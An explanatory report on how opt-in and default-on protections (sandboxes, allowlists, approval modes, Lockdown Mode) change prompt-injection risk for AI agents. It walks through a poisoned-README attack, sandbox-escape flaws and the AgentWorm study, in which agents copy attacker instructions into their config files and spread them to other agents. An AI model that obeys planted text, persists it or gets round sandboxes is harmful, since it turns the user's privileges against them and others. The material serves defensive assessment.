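# How optional security settings change how easily deployed AI agents can be attacked

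## AI agents, the attacks on them and the protections that are optional

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, browse the web or send messages for a user. Programmers use agents to write and test code, and companies use them to triage support tickets and monitor email. Well-known agents include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own machines.

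A deployed AI agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write, and it acts with its user's privileges. Anyone who can put text where the agent will read it may be able to steer what it does. Vendors supply protections against this, such as sandboxes, lists of permitted commands, requests for approval and limits on network access. Many of these are off by default, and others can be turned off. Two people who run the same agent on the same model can therefore face quite different risks.

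### The parts of a deployment

The model only produces text. An agent acts through the software around the model, called the harness, which finds tool requests in the model's output, runs the tools and adds the results to the model's next input. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a review of 274 papers, describes this loop in eight stages: the agent takes in the task, retrieves relevant material, reasons, plans, selects an action, executes it, observes the result and reflects on its own output. Simple agents skip some of these stages. The loop matters for security because a web page fetched in one round becomes part of the model's input in the next.

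The tools may include a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a file editor, a browser, a mail account or a link to an outside service. Many of them need credentials, such as passwords, access tokens or a logged-in browser session. Coding agents often need no extra credentials because they run programs with the same permissions as the user, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*.

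A deployment also has stored instructions, which are files of rules, preferences and notes that the harness loads whenever it starts, so that the user doesn't have to repeat them. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw adds such files to the model's prompt at every session without checking their integrity.

How much an agent may do on its own is separate from how capable its model is. Shahriar and colleagues grade autonomy from level 0, where the system only recommends, to level 3, where it plans and acts from end to end with little or no human involvement. They note that a level 1 assistant and a level 3 agent may run on the same model. Six government agencies from five countries directly link the risk an agent can introduce to the privileges it holds in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026).

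### Why the model confuses text with orders

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines a prompt injection as an attack in which someone other than the user or the AI misleads the model by slipping instructions into its conversation. The injection is indirect when the attacker hides those instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a file in a code repository.

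The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing in advance which part is command and which part is data, so that input cannot run as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models do not allow an equivalent fix. The model receives the vendor's instructions, the user's request and the fetched web page as one sequence of tokens (word fragments) and predicts the next token, with nothing in that process to separate instructions from data.

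To separate text from different sources, developers tag each stretch with its role, such as system, user or tool output, and train the model to rank the roles. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation of why this works only partly. It examines models' internal representations and concludes that a model infers who is speaking largely from how the text sounds, and that style outweighs the tag when the two conflict. The model can then give a passage on a web page the authority of a user because it reads like a user's request. Observing the model's behaviour would not be enough to confirm this explanation, since a model might also recognise the true source and obey anyway, with the same result for the operator.

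David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into using them on his behalf. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but David C doubts that they can fix the model. OpenAI, which sells agents, wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. If they are right, an operator has to plan for some injections succeeding against the model and for what happens afterwards.

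### One injection from planted text to harm

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of the attack surface of agents, gives a scenario in which a developer has a coding agent with web access and a shell. She asks it to find a popular Python project and set up a copy on her machine. An attacker has added instructions for AI agents to one project's README, the file that introduces the code to newcomers. The instructions are to download and run a program from the attacker's server.

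The attack starts with *content read*. The agent picks the project, copies it and opens the README, and the harness places the file's text in the model's context beside the developer's request. Reading a README is a normal part of the agent's job. The attacker has no account on the developer's machine and has never messaged her or the agent.

The next stage is *instruction followed*. Setting up a project usually involves downloading and running software, so the planted passage fits the task. The model may treat it as another setup step and add the attacker's instruction to the agent's plan. This attempt fails if the model disregards the passage.

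At the *tool called* step, the model's output is still only text. The harness turns it into a shell command and runs the command with the developer's permissions, unless a check intervenes.

The last stage is *damage done or made lasting*. The attacker's program can now read the developer's access keys, send her source code elsewhere or alter her files. It can also make changes that take effect later. NVIDIA's team singles out the agent's own configuration and instruction files, because changes to them affect the agent's behaviour in every later session, and some of the scripts they define run outside any sandbox. After such a change, closing the session or deleting the README does not end the attack. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026) describes a similar sequence in OpenClaw, from the model's context to its tools to its stored state, and adds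 a further stage in which scheduled tasks repeat the effect while nobody is using the agent.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes this kind of attack as requiring both a source, meaning some way to influence the agent, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here the README is the source and the shell is the sink. For an agent that handles email, the inbox is a source and the ability to send mail is a sink. A defender can stop the attack by removing either one, but this may also prevent the agent from doing the work the user wanted it for.

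### The families of protection

Protections exist for each of these steps. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, separates probabilistic controls from deterministic ones. A probabilistic control makes an attack less likely to work. A deterministic control uses ordinary software to enforce a limit whatever text the model produces, provided the software has no flaws and is configured correctly. The table applies this distinction to eight families of protections, listed roughly in the order an injection encounters them. Authentication comes last because an injection may not encounter it at all.

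| Family | Where it acts | What it can guarantee | What it cannot guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Inside the model | Nothing outright; the model follows fewer injections | That an unfamiliar injection fails |
| Written instructions to the model | In the model's context | Nothing outright; the model has the owner's rules in view | That the rules prevail over planted text |
| Input and action classifiers | Before the model reads, or before a tool runs | Nothing outright; they catch many attacks that resemble known ones | That they recognise a plausible new one |
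| Permission prompts | Before a tool runs | That certain actions wait for a person's answer | That the person reads and understands the request |
| Command allowlist | In the harness, before a shell command | That the harness starts no command off the list | That a listed command does only harmless things |
| Sandbox | In the operating system or a virtual machine | That the tools reach only what lies inside the boundary | The safety of anything inside the boundary |
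| Network limits | On outgoing connections | That no connection reaches a forbidden destination | That no data leaves through a permitted one |
| Gateway authentication | On incoming connections | That only approved parties can instruct the agent directly | That the content the agent reads is harmless |

Even a good classifier is unlikely to filter out all malicious text. OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks have come to resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories, and that spotting one is about as hard as spotting a lie, often without the context that would expose it. David C advises buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

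Command allowlists and sandboxes both block actions, but they work at different levels. The harness checks a command before starting it, but NVIDIA's team explains that it cannot monitor or control any further process the command starts. A sandbox at the operating-system level covers every process inside it, however the process began. The team therefore regards command lists as a useful second layer but not a substitute for isolation.

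Strangers can attack an agent even when authentication ensures that only its operator can send it messages, because the agent still reads search results and web pages, any of which can contain an injection. OpenClaw's developers warn operators in its documentation not to assume that authentication keeps strangers out.

Probabilistic protections are still useful. The developer in the README scenario needed a network connection to fetch the project, so a sandbox strict enough to prevent every conceivable harm would also have stopped her from doing her task. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that deterministic controls alone may not balance security and usefulness well, and recommends adding classifiers. OpenClaw's developers likewise call the choice of a robust model the first and cheapest layer, and reserve hard enforcement for damage the operator could not accept.

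### Opt-in, default-on and enforced

A protection can appear in a product's documentation and still be doing nothing on a particular machine. Three terms describe how much depends on the person who runs the agent:

- An opt-in protection exists in the product but has no effect until the user or an administrator turns it on.
- A default-on protection is active from installation, and the operator may turn it off.
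- An enforced protection is one that the person running the agent cannot turn off, because the vendor or an administrator has fixed it.

Permission prompts are default-on if a harness asks for approval from its first start but also offers a bypass mode in which the agent acts without asking. The company-wide lists of forbidden files and destinations that NVIDIA's team recommends are an enforced protection, because no local setting or user approval can override them. OpenClaw's sandboxing and command approval lists were opt-in when Zhang and colleagues examined the product.

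Terms such as "opt-in" and "default-on" describe the product, and a given deployment can differ. A careful operator may enable an opt-in sandbox, and a hurried one may disable default-on prompts. The default applies when nobody changes the setting. Government agencies have pressed software makers for secure defaults since at least 2023, when CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and its partners urged that every customer start from a secure configuration. They define a product as secure by default if customers can use it safely "out of the box", with little or no configuration and at no additional cost.

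In the list above, "enforced" refers only to whether the operator can remove a protection or leave it off. The word can also describe constraints that the agent cannot override, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise operators to set. Even an opt-in sandbox is enforced in this second sense, because persuading the model cannot remove it once it is in place. NVIDIA's team observes that coding tools often keep their command lists in the project folder, where the agent itself may be able to write. An injection that reaches such a file can loosen a protection that the operator deliberately switched on. The team therefore wants configuration files closed to the agent altogether, with no option for the user to approve an exception.

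### Attack feasibility and attack success rate

Attack feasibility means whether an attacker with a given kind of access can complete the whole attack, how many tries it takes and what it costs. To assess it, security researchers first define a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, what they can access and what the system trusts. One attacker may be able to edit a public web page, while another can publish an add-on that the agent installs, and a deployment may withstand only one of them.

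The usual measurement is the attack success rate, which can be calculated per attempt or per scenario. Suppose testers make ten attempts in each of 50 scenarios, succeeding once in each of 20 scenarios and failing every time in the other 30. The success rate is 4% per attempt (20 of 500) and 40% per scenario (20 of 50). The rate per attempt is more relevant for an attacker who has only one chance, and the rate per scenario for one who can keep trying.

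Repeated attempts can quickly raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 5% per attempt, 20 attempts give about a 64% chance. Real attempts are not independent. An adaptive attacker, who learns from each failure and changes the attack in response to the defence, may do better than the formula, while someone who reuses one fixed text may keep failing for the same reason. David C points out that attackers will probably have to hone an attack, and that the failed tool calls give a watchful operator a chance to notice.

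Published rates often carry the name of a model, as though they were a property of the model. The four steps of the README attack show what is missing. The probability of harm in one attempt is a product:

P(harm) = P(content read) × P(instruction followed, given that) × P(tool call runs, given that) × P(damage, given that)

A test of the model's resistance to injections estimates the second factor, and the deployment's settings largely determine the third and fourth. If a model follows 5% of the planted instructions it reads, and the deployment runs commands unchecked with an open network, an attacker who wants the developer's access keys will get them in close to 5% of the cases where the model reads the instruction. If the operator then limits the network to a few trusted sites, none of which the attacker can use to receive data, the theft will almost always fail, even though the model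 follows planted instructions as often as before. An attacker who only wants to corrupt files in the project folder will still succeed in close to 5% of cases, because a network limit doesn't protect those files.

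## Establishing which protections are on and whether they take effect

An assessor first has to find out how a deployment is set up. Reading a configuration file is not enough. For each control there are three questions:

- What does the settings file contain?
- What does the harness apply after combining all its sources of settings?
- What happens in a harmless test?

A protection can be turned on in a settings file and still not take effect. The harness may ignore the value in that file, another file may override it, or the control may fail to start on a particular machine.

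### From the settings file to a harmless test

Claude Code, for example, has settings at several levels. A personal settings file in the user's home folder applies to all of that user's projects. Each project can also have a shared settings file, which developers receive along with the code, and a local file for one person's preferences. Administrators can add managed settings, and Anthropic states that no other level, including options typed at start-up, can override a managed permission rule.

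Suppose a developer selects Manual mode in her personal settings file so that the harness asks her before most edits, commands and network requests. She then opens a project whose shared settings file selects auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in her place. According to Anthropic's documentation of November 2026, a project file outranks a personal one, but Claude Code does not accept auto mode from a project file. In this case it uses the built-in default instead of her personal setting. That default is auto mode for interactive terminal sessions, so her session starts in auto mode even though she selected Manual. An assessor who looked only at her personal file would record the wrong mode, but the status bar of the running session shows the right one.

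Anthropic also describes a harmless way to find out which model is acting as the classifier. The user starts an auto-mode session with a debug log, has the agent request example.com, and searches the log for the review of that request. Sometimes the log has no such entry, because Anthropic's servers reviewed the action or a permission rule covered the request before any review.

The same approach works for other controls. The assessor tries something that the control should block but that would do no harm if it succeeded, such as creating an empty file outside the project folder. It helps to try a permitted action too, since a broken internet connection looks just like a working network limit. The assessor should check the result on the machine rather than rely on the agent's reply, because a model may decline a request that the harness would have allowed, or report creating a file when it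 didn't.

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) built this kind of test for four open-source agents. They recorded file and network events in the operating system's kernel as they happened, because an agent might undo an effect before anyone looked. They restored each virtual machine to a clean copy before every test so one test could not influence the next.

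*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) separates instructions written for the model, which are advisory, from permission rules, sandboxes and operating-system isolation, which software enforces. Soldani considers the most persistent error in current practice to be the belief that a line in a project's instruction file constrains the agent. In an inventory of protections, a line such as "never contact outside servers" in that file counts as a preference. Soldani also notes that a user can unset every enforced control except managed policy.

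### Product defaults and their dates

A product's defaults depend on its version, so an assessor should record a version and a date beside every default. For example, Claude Code's interactive sessions have started in auto mode on every plan since version 2.1.283. Soldani checked parts of his handbook against version 2.1.246 in late August 2026 and all of it against 2.1.322 on 12 November, so that change fell between the two dates. Between the two editions of the handbook, Anthropic added 41 pages to its documentation and removed 29, leaving 203.

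The table lists the defaults of five products, as described by their vendors. The sources are OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* and its pages on permissions, Cursor's *Agent Security*, and OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026).

| Product and date | State at installation | Restriction that someone has to switch on | Who can change it |
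|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, June 2026 | Tools run directly on the host machine | A sandbox for tools and, optionally, for the browser | The operator, for all agents or for a single one |
| Claude Code, November 2026 (sandbox details from June) | A classifier reviews actions in interactive sessions; scripted runs start in Manual mode; there is no sandbox | A sandbox for shell commands, with network access closed until someone approves a domain | The user; administrators can fix most of it through managed settings |
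| Cursor, September 2026 | Terminal commands and external tools need approval; Cursor's own tools reach only GitHub, directly linked pages and search providers | Workspace trust, a check on opening an unfamiliar project | The user; an organisation can enforce workspace trust |
| Codex, February 2026 | No network access | A list of permitted domains and request types, for use once the developer has opened network access | The developer |
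| ChatGPT, June 2026 | Live web access, connected services and Agent Mode are available | Lockdown Mode | The user of a personal account; the administrator of an enterprise workspace |

When an OpenClaw operator turns on the sandbox, the tools run inside it, but the gateway that receives messages stays on the host. The documentation shipped with version 2026.6.9 still describes the sandbox as optional. OpenClaw's developers say it is "not a perfect security boundary", though it materially limits access to files and processes.

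Since version 2.1.302, Claude Code's scripted runs, in which no person is present to approve actions, have started in Manual mode unless someone chooses another mode. The harness then denies any action that needs approval, unless a rule or another program grants it. Before that version, some of these runs could start in auto mode, so the same script may have different protections on two of a company's machines if one has an older version.

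Cursor's agent needs approval to run commands, use external tools or edit configuration files, but it can change most files in the workspace without asking, and it saves the changes to disk immediately. Cursor warns that a program set to reload changed files automatically may run an edit before the user has reviewed it. Users can let trusted commands run without approval through an allowlist or a classifier, but Cursor calls these options "best-effort guardrails" rather than a hard security boundary. Workspace trust has a restricted mode, but it disables the AI features, so Cursor advises people to open untrusted projects in a basic text editor.

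*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses, including Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, in their July 2026 releases. The simplest harness's only safety controls were limits on cost and number of steps. Codex CLI had the most elaborate design, with policy rules, a language model that reviews approvals, and operating-system sandboxes for three platforms. This comparison helps an assessor decide what to look for, but the assessor still has to consult the documentation for the installed version and test the installation to learn which protections are active in a new copy of Gemini CLI or OpenCode.

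### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts the features that a prompt injection could use to send a user's data to an outsider. OpenAI introduced it on 13 February 2026 as a deterministic control.

When someone turns the setting on, it limits or disables:

- live web access, and images in responses
- Deep Research, which compiles reports from many sources, including its shopping version
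- Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on its own
- network access from Canvas, the workspace for editing documents and code
- live connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services
- file downloads

ChatGPT can still browse, but only cached pages, which are copies that OpenAI already holds, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Otherwise, an injection could get the model to open a web address that contains part of the user's conversation, and the owner of that address would receive the text even if the page were blank.

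Lockdown Mode removes ways for data to get out, and OpenAI describes its purpose as preventing data theft. Cached pages can still contain injections that the model may follow, so a user whose main worry is that planted text might distort a summary gains much less from the setting.

At first only organisations could use Lockdown Mode, through ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu, ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Teachers. Their administrators enable it by creating a role in the workspace settings. On 4 June 2026 OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to Business accounts that customers set up themselves. Personal users find it under the security settings. OpenAI said in February that it had designed the setting for a small group, such as executives and the security teams of prominent organisations, and that most users did not need it.

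Two organisations with Lockdown Mode on may still have different protection. Administrators can choose which apps and actions within them remain available, because some essential work depends on them. An app that can only read a calendar gives an attacker fewer opportunities than one that can also send invitations to outside addresses. The inventory should therefore list the permitted actions as well as whether Lockdown Mode is on.

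OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels at the same time. They appear beside certain features in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and Codex, including Codex's network access setting. The labels explain the risk to users but don't block anything, so an assessor should not count them as a control.

### Which known mechanisms open-source agents use

Operating systems have long had to run untrusted programs. Pirch and colleagues checked four open-source agents for nine of the protections that developers built for this purpose. The agents were OpenClaw, the security-focused IronClaw, the deliberately small Nanobot, and NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a container. Each uses only some of the protections that operating systems offer.

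Sandboxing is the most developed of the nine. NemoClaw puts the whole agent in a sandbox, while IronClaw isolates tools when the agent calls them directly. OpenClaw and Nanobot leave sandboxing off by default. Nanobot's sandbox works only on Linux, and its developers keep it off so that the product behaves the same on Windows and macOS. IronClaw has a list of network addresses its tools are permitted to reach, and only NemoClaw filters network traffic more broadly.

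None of the four agents deliberately isolates one tool call from the next. The results of every call go into the same model context, where the output of a malicious tool can influence later calls. An operating system, by contrast, keeps the memory of separate programs apart. Most also keep their logs in simple files that a malicious add-on can overwrite, which makes an incident harder to reconstruct.

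The researchers then ran 16 attacks. They counted an attack as successful if the attacker reached the goal at least once in up to three attempts, so the results are rates per scenario. Some attacks did not apply to agents that lacked the relevant feature.

| Agent | Sandbox during the test | Successful attacks, out of those that applied | Successes among the five sandbox attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
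| OpenClaw | Off, as by default | 16 of 16 | 5 |
| IronClaw | On for tools called directly | 7 of 12 | 1 |
| Nanobot | On; the researchers enabled it | 7 of 15 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | On for the whole agent | 11 of 16 | 1 |

The last column is consistent with an enabled sandbox stopping the attacks it is meant to stop. But the agents differ in many other ways, and nobody ran OpenClaw with its own sandbox on, so this is not a controlled comparison. The two successful attacks on IronClaw and NemoClaw exploited small mistakes in otherwise working sandboxes. Sandboxing did little against the other categories of attack. For example, on all four agents an attacker could read another user's session and have messages sent to strangers.

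Pirch and colleagues used recommended default settings wherever possible, since most users would have those. Their attackers could message the agent or get a malicious add-on installed, which is more access than someone who only controls a web page has. They also assumed that an attacker can always manipulate the model, and they ran most tests on a single open-weight model. When they repeated the IronClaw tests with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most attacks still worked, some only after rewording, and one attack on GPT-5.5 failed within their budget. The results are good evidence of what the harnesses enforce, but they provide little evidence of how often an attack from a web page would succeed against the same agents.

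### Settings that are on but do not protect

A protection that is turned on may not take effect. Claude Code's sandbox needs two extra packages on Linux. If either is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox, even though the settings file still lists it as enabled. The same happens on native Windows, which the sandbox does not support. Anthropic provides another setting that prevents Claude Code from starting in these cases. Without it, the same company-wide settings file can protect developers on Macs but leave some of their colleagues on Linux or Windows without a sandbox.

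A rule may also have no effect because the harness never checks anything against it. Claude Code accepts a rule that denies its search tool access to a particular folder but doesn't check searches against it, so the operator has to write a rule about reading the folder instead. A .claudeignore file also does nothing, although its name suggests that it hides files from the agent. In other cases the rule works but covers the wrong place. A rule in a user's personal settings that blocks "/secrets" applies to a folder of that name inside Claude Code's own configuration folder, so the project's secrets folder stays readable.

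Rules about shell commands have a more basic weakness, because they match the text of a command, and a differently written command may still run a denied program. Anthropic therefore says that such a rule is not a security boundary and recommends the sandbox where a restriction must hold. Rules that allow commands can also permit more than the operator intended. Some development tools are made to launch other programs, and a rule that allows every use of such a tool also allows whatever it launches. When a user chooses "don't ask again" for a command, Claude Code saves a rule that applies to later sessions throughout the repository, so a single approval may still apply months later.

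Operators can misread how rules combine. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require it to ask, then allow rules, and it applies the first match. A narrow allow rule therefore cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. This order errs on the side of safety, but users can install "mods", add-ons that run inside Claude Code and can take part in its permission decisions. On a machine with neither managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login, a mod can approve an action that a deny rule would have blocked. An assessor who reads the rules without listing the installed mods could wrongly conclude that such an action is blocked.

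Turning on one protection can relax another. When a user enables Claude Code's sandbox, commands inside it run without approval by default, even if the user has a general rule requiring approval for every shell command. Anthropic's reasoning is that the sandbox boundary replaces the approval prompt. More specific rules, such as one about publishing code, still trigger a prompt. Users who want both protections can choose a sandbox mode that keeps the usual prompts.

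The sandbox may also restrict less than its name suggests. By default, sandboxed commands can write only to the project folder, but they can read almost the whole computer, including the folders where developers usually keep access keys. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent may ask permission to run it outside. Administrators can disable this option, but they cannot fully lock the list of commands exempt from the sandbox. Claude Code merges the entries from all settings levels, so a developer can always add more.

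The checks that look for dangerous add-ons also need testing. OpenClaw's security audit searches add-ons for risky code, but Pirch and colleagues found that it recognised one way of writing a risky function call and missed equivalent ones. An operator could run this audit, see no warnings and still have a malicious add-on installed.

### The sandbox flaws of July and October 2026

A correctly configured sandbox can still contain programming errors. In July 2026 the security company Pillar Security published flaws affecting four coding agents, which The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* and Techzine reported along with the vendors' responses:

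- In Cursor, a project's configuration could cause commands to run outside the sandbox, which Cursor fixed in version 3.0.0.
- Codex CLI judged a command safe by its name alone, which OpenAI fixed in version 0.95.0.
- Cursor, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI let agents reach a privileged service outside the sandbox, a problem that the vendors have since resolved.
- Google's Antigravity had two flaws that Google rated as hard to exploit and, according to The Next Web, did not patch.

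Pillar Security disputes Google's rating. The attacks require a developer to trust a malicious repository, which Pillar considers an everyday risk for people who use coding agents. The README scenario supports that view, because the task was only to download an unfamiliar project.

In October the security company AIR disclosed a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a service for running code in isolation, that could let data leave through an approved server. Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that Vercel had no patch as of 13 October. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out.

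The settings file looks the same before and after a patch. A harmless test usually gives the same result too, because the sandbox blocks ordinary attempts in both versions. To catch known flaws, the assessor has to compare the installed version with the vendor's security notices. Where no patch exists, the operator can reduce what the sandbox contains, for example by keeping long-lived access keys out of it.

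### A worked inventory

At a hypothetical company, developers use Claude Code 2.1.322 on Linux laptops. The administrator has enabled the sandbox in managed settings, limited network access to the company's code host and package server, and locked the list of allowed domains so that developers cannot extend it. An assessor examines one laptop, which is missing a package the sandbox needs.

The assessor first opens a normal session to see which mode it starts in. For the remaining tests he switches to Manual mode and approves each command himself, so he does not mistake the classifier's refusal for a working sandbox.

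| Control | Settings file | What the harness applies | Harmless test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | The personal file selects Manual; the project file selects auto | Auto mode | The status bar shows auto mode |
| Sandbox | The managed file enables it | No sandbox, after a warning at start-up | A command creates an empty file outside the project folder |
| Network limit | The managed file permits two domains | No limit on shell commands, because the sandbox is not running | A command fetches example.com |
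| Ban on searching the secrets folder | The project file denies the search tool access | Nothing, because the harness does not compare searches with this rule | A search finds a marker word in a dummy file |
| Ban on reading access keys | No entry | Nothing | A command reads a dummy file placed beside the keys |

The files list four of the five controls, but none of the five works on this laptop. In the README scenario, a model that follows the planted instruction could now read the developer's keys and send them to the attacker over the open network. The classifier is the only remaining defense against this attack.

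Installing the missing package would restore the sandbox and the network limit. The administrator can find other laptops with the same problem by setting Claude Code not to start without a sandbox. She can replace the search rule with a rule against reading the secrets folder, and block sandboxed commands from reading the folders that hold access keys. She can restore manual approval by selecting Manual in the managed settings, which override both of the other files. The assessor should then repeat the tests with the sandbox running, because sandboxed commands run without approval by default, even in Manual mode.

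## Matching each protection to the step of the attack it stops

A protection can work as designed and still fail to stop an attack if the attack never passes through the place where the protection acts. One example is AgentWorm, a self-spreading attack that Zhang and colleagues built and tested on OpenClaw. They measured each step separately, then repeated the test with OpenClaw's opt-in protections switched on.

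A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to the next. AgentWorm spreads as text instructions that an infected agent passes to other agents in a shared chat. Any agent that adopts the instructions passes them on.

### How AgentWorm works

The attacker in this threat model can post in a channel that agents read, publish add-ons ("skills") on OpenClaw's public marketplace, and run a web page. They have no access to the victim's machine, credentials or model. The attack has three steps:

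- *Persistence:* the agent writes the attacker's instructions into AGENTS.md, a file of operating rules that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session.
- *Execution:* a new session starts, the harness loads the file, and the agent carries out the attacker's task.
- *Propagation:* the agent passes the instructions to others when it next does something in a shared channel.

In this attack the lasting change comes first and the later steps depend on it, whereas in the README scenario it came at the end.

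Zhang and colleagues ran OpenClaw 2026.3.12 with its default settings on an isolated network. The instructions could reach a victim by three routes: a link to a web page, a skill from the marketplace, or a direct message with text to copy. The three payloads, or tasks for the infected agent, were collecting information about the host machine, wasting computing resources, and fetching further orders from the attacker's server. The researchers tried each of the nine combinations of route and payload 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. They scripted the first infection and prepared the web pages and skills, but the agents made every later decision themselves.

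The researchers checked each step by its effects. They read the victim's AGENTS.md to check persistence. To check execution, they restarted the session and looked for a file that the payload would create. To check propagation, they sent the agent a routine request in a new channel and looked for the instructions in its reply. A trial was an overall success only if all three steps succeeded.

Overall, 63% of trials succeeded. The infected agent could try up to three times to infect each victim, so this is closer to a rate per scenario than a rate per attempt. The rate ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Skills were the most effective route at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. In each of 90 further trials, the instructions were still in the file after five restarts.

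### What command restriction and the sandbox stopped

OpenClaw has two built-in protections that could interrupt this sequence. Command restriction limits the shell to an allowlist or disables it. The researchers' allowlist contained only a few commands for harmless tasks such as reading files. The sandbox runs the agent's tools in a Docker container with its own file system. In this test, OpenClaw discarded that file system at the end of the session.

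The researchers tested both protections on four of the five models, with 180 trials per setting. They took the baseline from the same four models in the main experiment.

| Setting | Persistence | Execution | Propagation | All three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no added protection | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Command restriction | 0.75 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Sandbox | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Command restriction and sandbox | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

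Command restriction prevented the payload from running, but three quarters of the agents still wrote the attacker's instructions into their own files and 70% still passed them on. The small falls in those two columns could easily be due to chance. Command restriction matches the sandbox's zero in the last column because an attack counts as successful only if all three steps succeed.

The restriction missed these steps because it covers only the shell. OpenClaw's agents edit files with a separate file tool and send messages through their chat connections, so neither persistence nor propagation needs a shell command. Zhang and colleagues call agents infected this way "asymptomatic carriers". If an operator later relaxes the restriction, perhaps to let the agent build software, the next session could run a payload that has been in AGENTS.md for weeks.

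Carriers also keep the outbreak going. The researchers' model assumes each agent has five contacts per interaction cycle. At the baseline propagation rate of 0.76, an infected agent would pass the instructions to about 3.8 others per cycle (5 × 0.76). With command restriction, it would still pass them to 3.5. This protection may satisfy an operator who cares only about the data on their own machine, but it does almost nothing for the other people in the channel.

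Even the zero for execution has a limited scope, because all three payloads in the defence tests used shell commands that the restriction forbids. Zhang and colleagues say the payload that fetches further orders can work without the shell. Command restriction would not cover a version that relied only on the agent's web tool.

The model Kimi-K2.5 showed a similar pattern without any added protection. It often wrote the instructions into its file and then refused to run the commands after the restart. Its persistence rate was 65% and its execution rate was 48%, but it passed the instructions on in 55% of trials.

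The sandbox stops the attack at an earlier step. The agent may follow the attacker's instructions and edit AGENTS.md, but it edits a copy inside the container. The file on the host stays the same, so the next session starts with the owner's original rules and has no attacker instructions to execute or pass on.

### Why written instructions stopped fewer attacks

Without changing the software, operators can also add security rules to the files that OpenClaw loads into the model's context. Zhang and colleagues took rules from guides and templates that OpenClaw users had published, and tested three levels of strictness. The first level is a general instruction to be careful, for example with links and untrusted commands. The second adds a rule that outside content is data and never instructions. The third also names the agent's configuration files and forbids the agent to change them on instructions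 from a message, web page or skill.

| Route of infection | No added rules | General caution | Outside content is data | Configuration files named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Skill | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Direct message | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| All routes | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

The strictest rules prevented a substantial share of infections, but more than a third of the attacks still succeeded, even though the rules described this exact attack. With 180 trials at each level, the drop from 0.55 to 0.53 is small enough to be noise. The rise from 0.65 to 0.75 on the skill route could also be due to chance, because each figure comes from only 60 trials, though the researchers offer an explanation for it.

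In the records of failed defences, the model typically read the owner's rule and the attacker's instructions in the same file, gave them equal authority, and followed whichever was easier to act on. That was often the attacker's text, because it was a list of concrete steps.

A security concept from 1972 helps to explain why these rules are weaker than the sandbox. In a report for the US Air Force, James P. Anderson set out criteria for a reference monitor, the part of a system that checks each attempt to use a protected resource:

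- It must be impossible to bypass, so that every attempt goes through the check.
- It must be tamper-proof, so that the programs it checks cannot alter it.
- It must be verifiable, so that people can establish that it works correctly.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) applies these criteria to AI agents and concludes that rules written in the prompt satisfy none of them. For example, a rule might forbid editing AGENTS.md at a stranger's request. Nothing forces the model to apply the rule before it calls the file tool, so the edit can go ahead unchecked. The agent can also rewrite the file that contains the rule. And nobody can tell from the rule's wording how the model will respond to every message it might receive.

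The sandbox comes much closer to meeting the criteria, provided the agent cannot change the sandbox's settings. Every tool call runs inside the container, and an assessor can test the boundary without predicting the model's behaviour. However, the sandbox flaws of July 2026 show that such software still contains mistakes.

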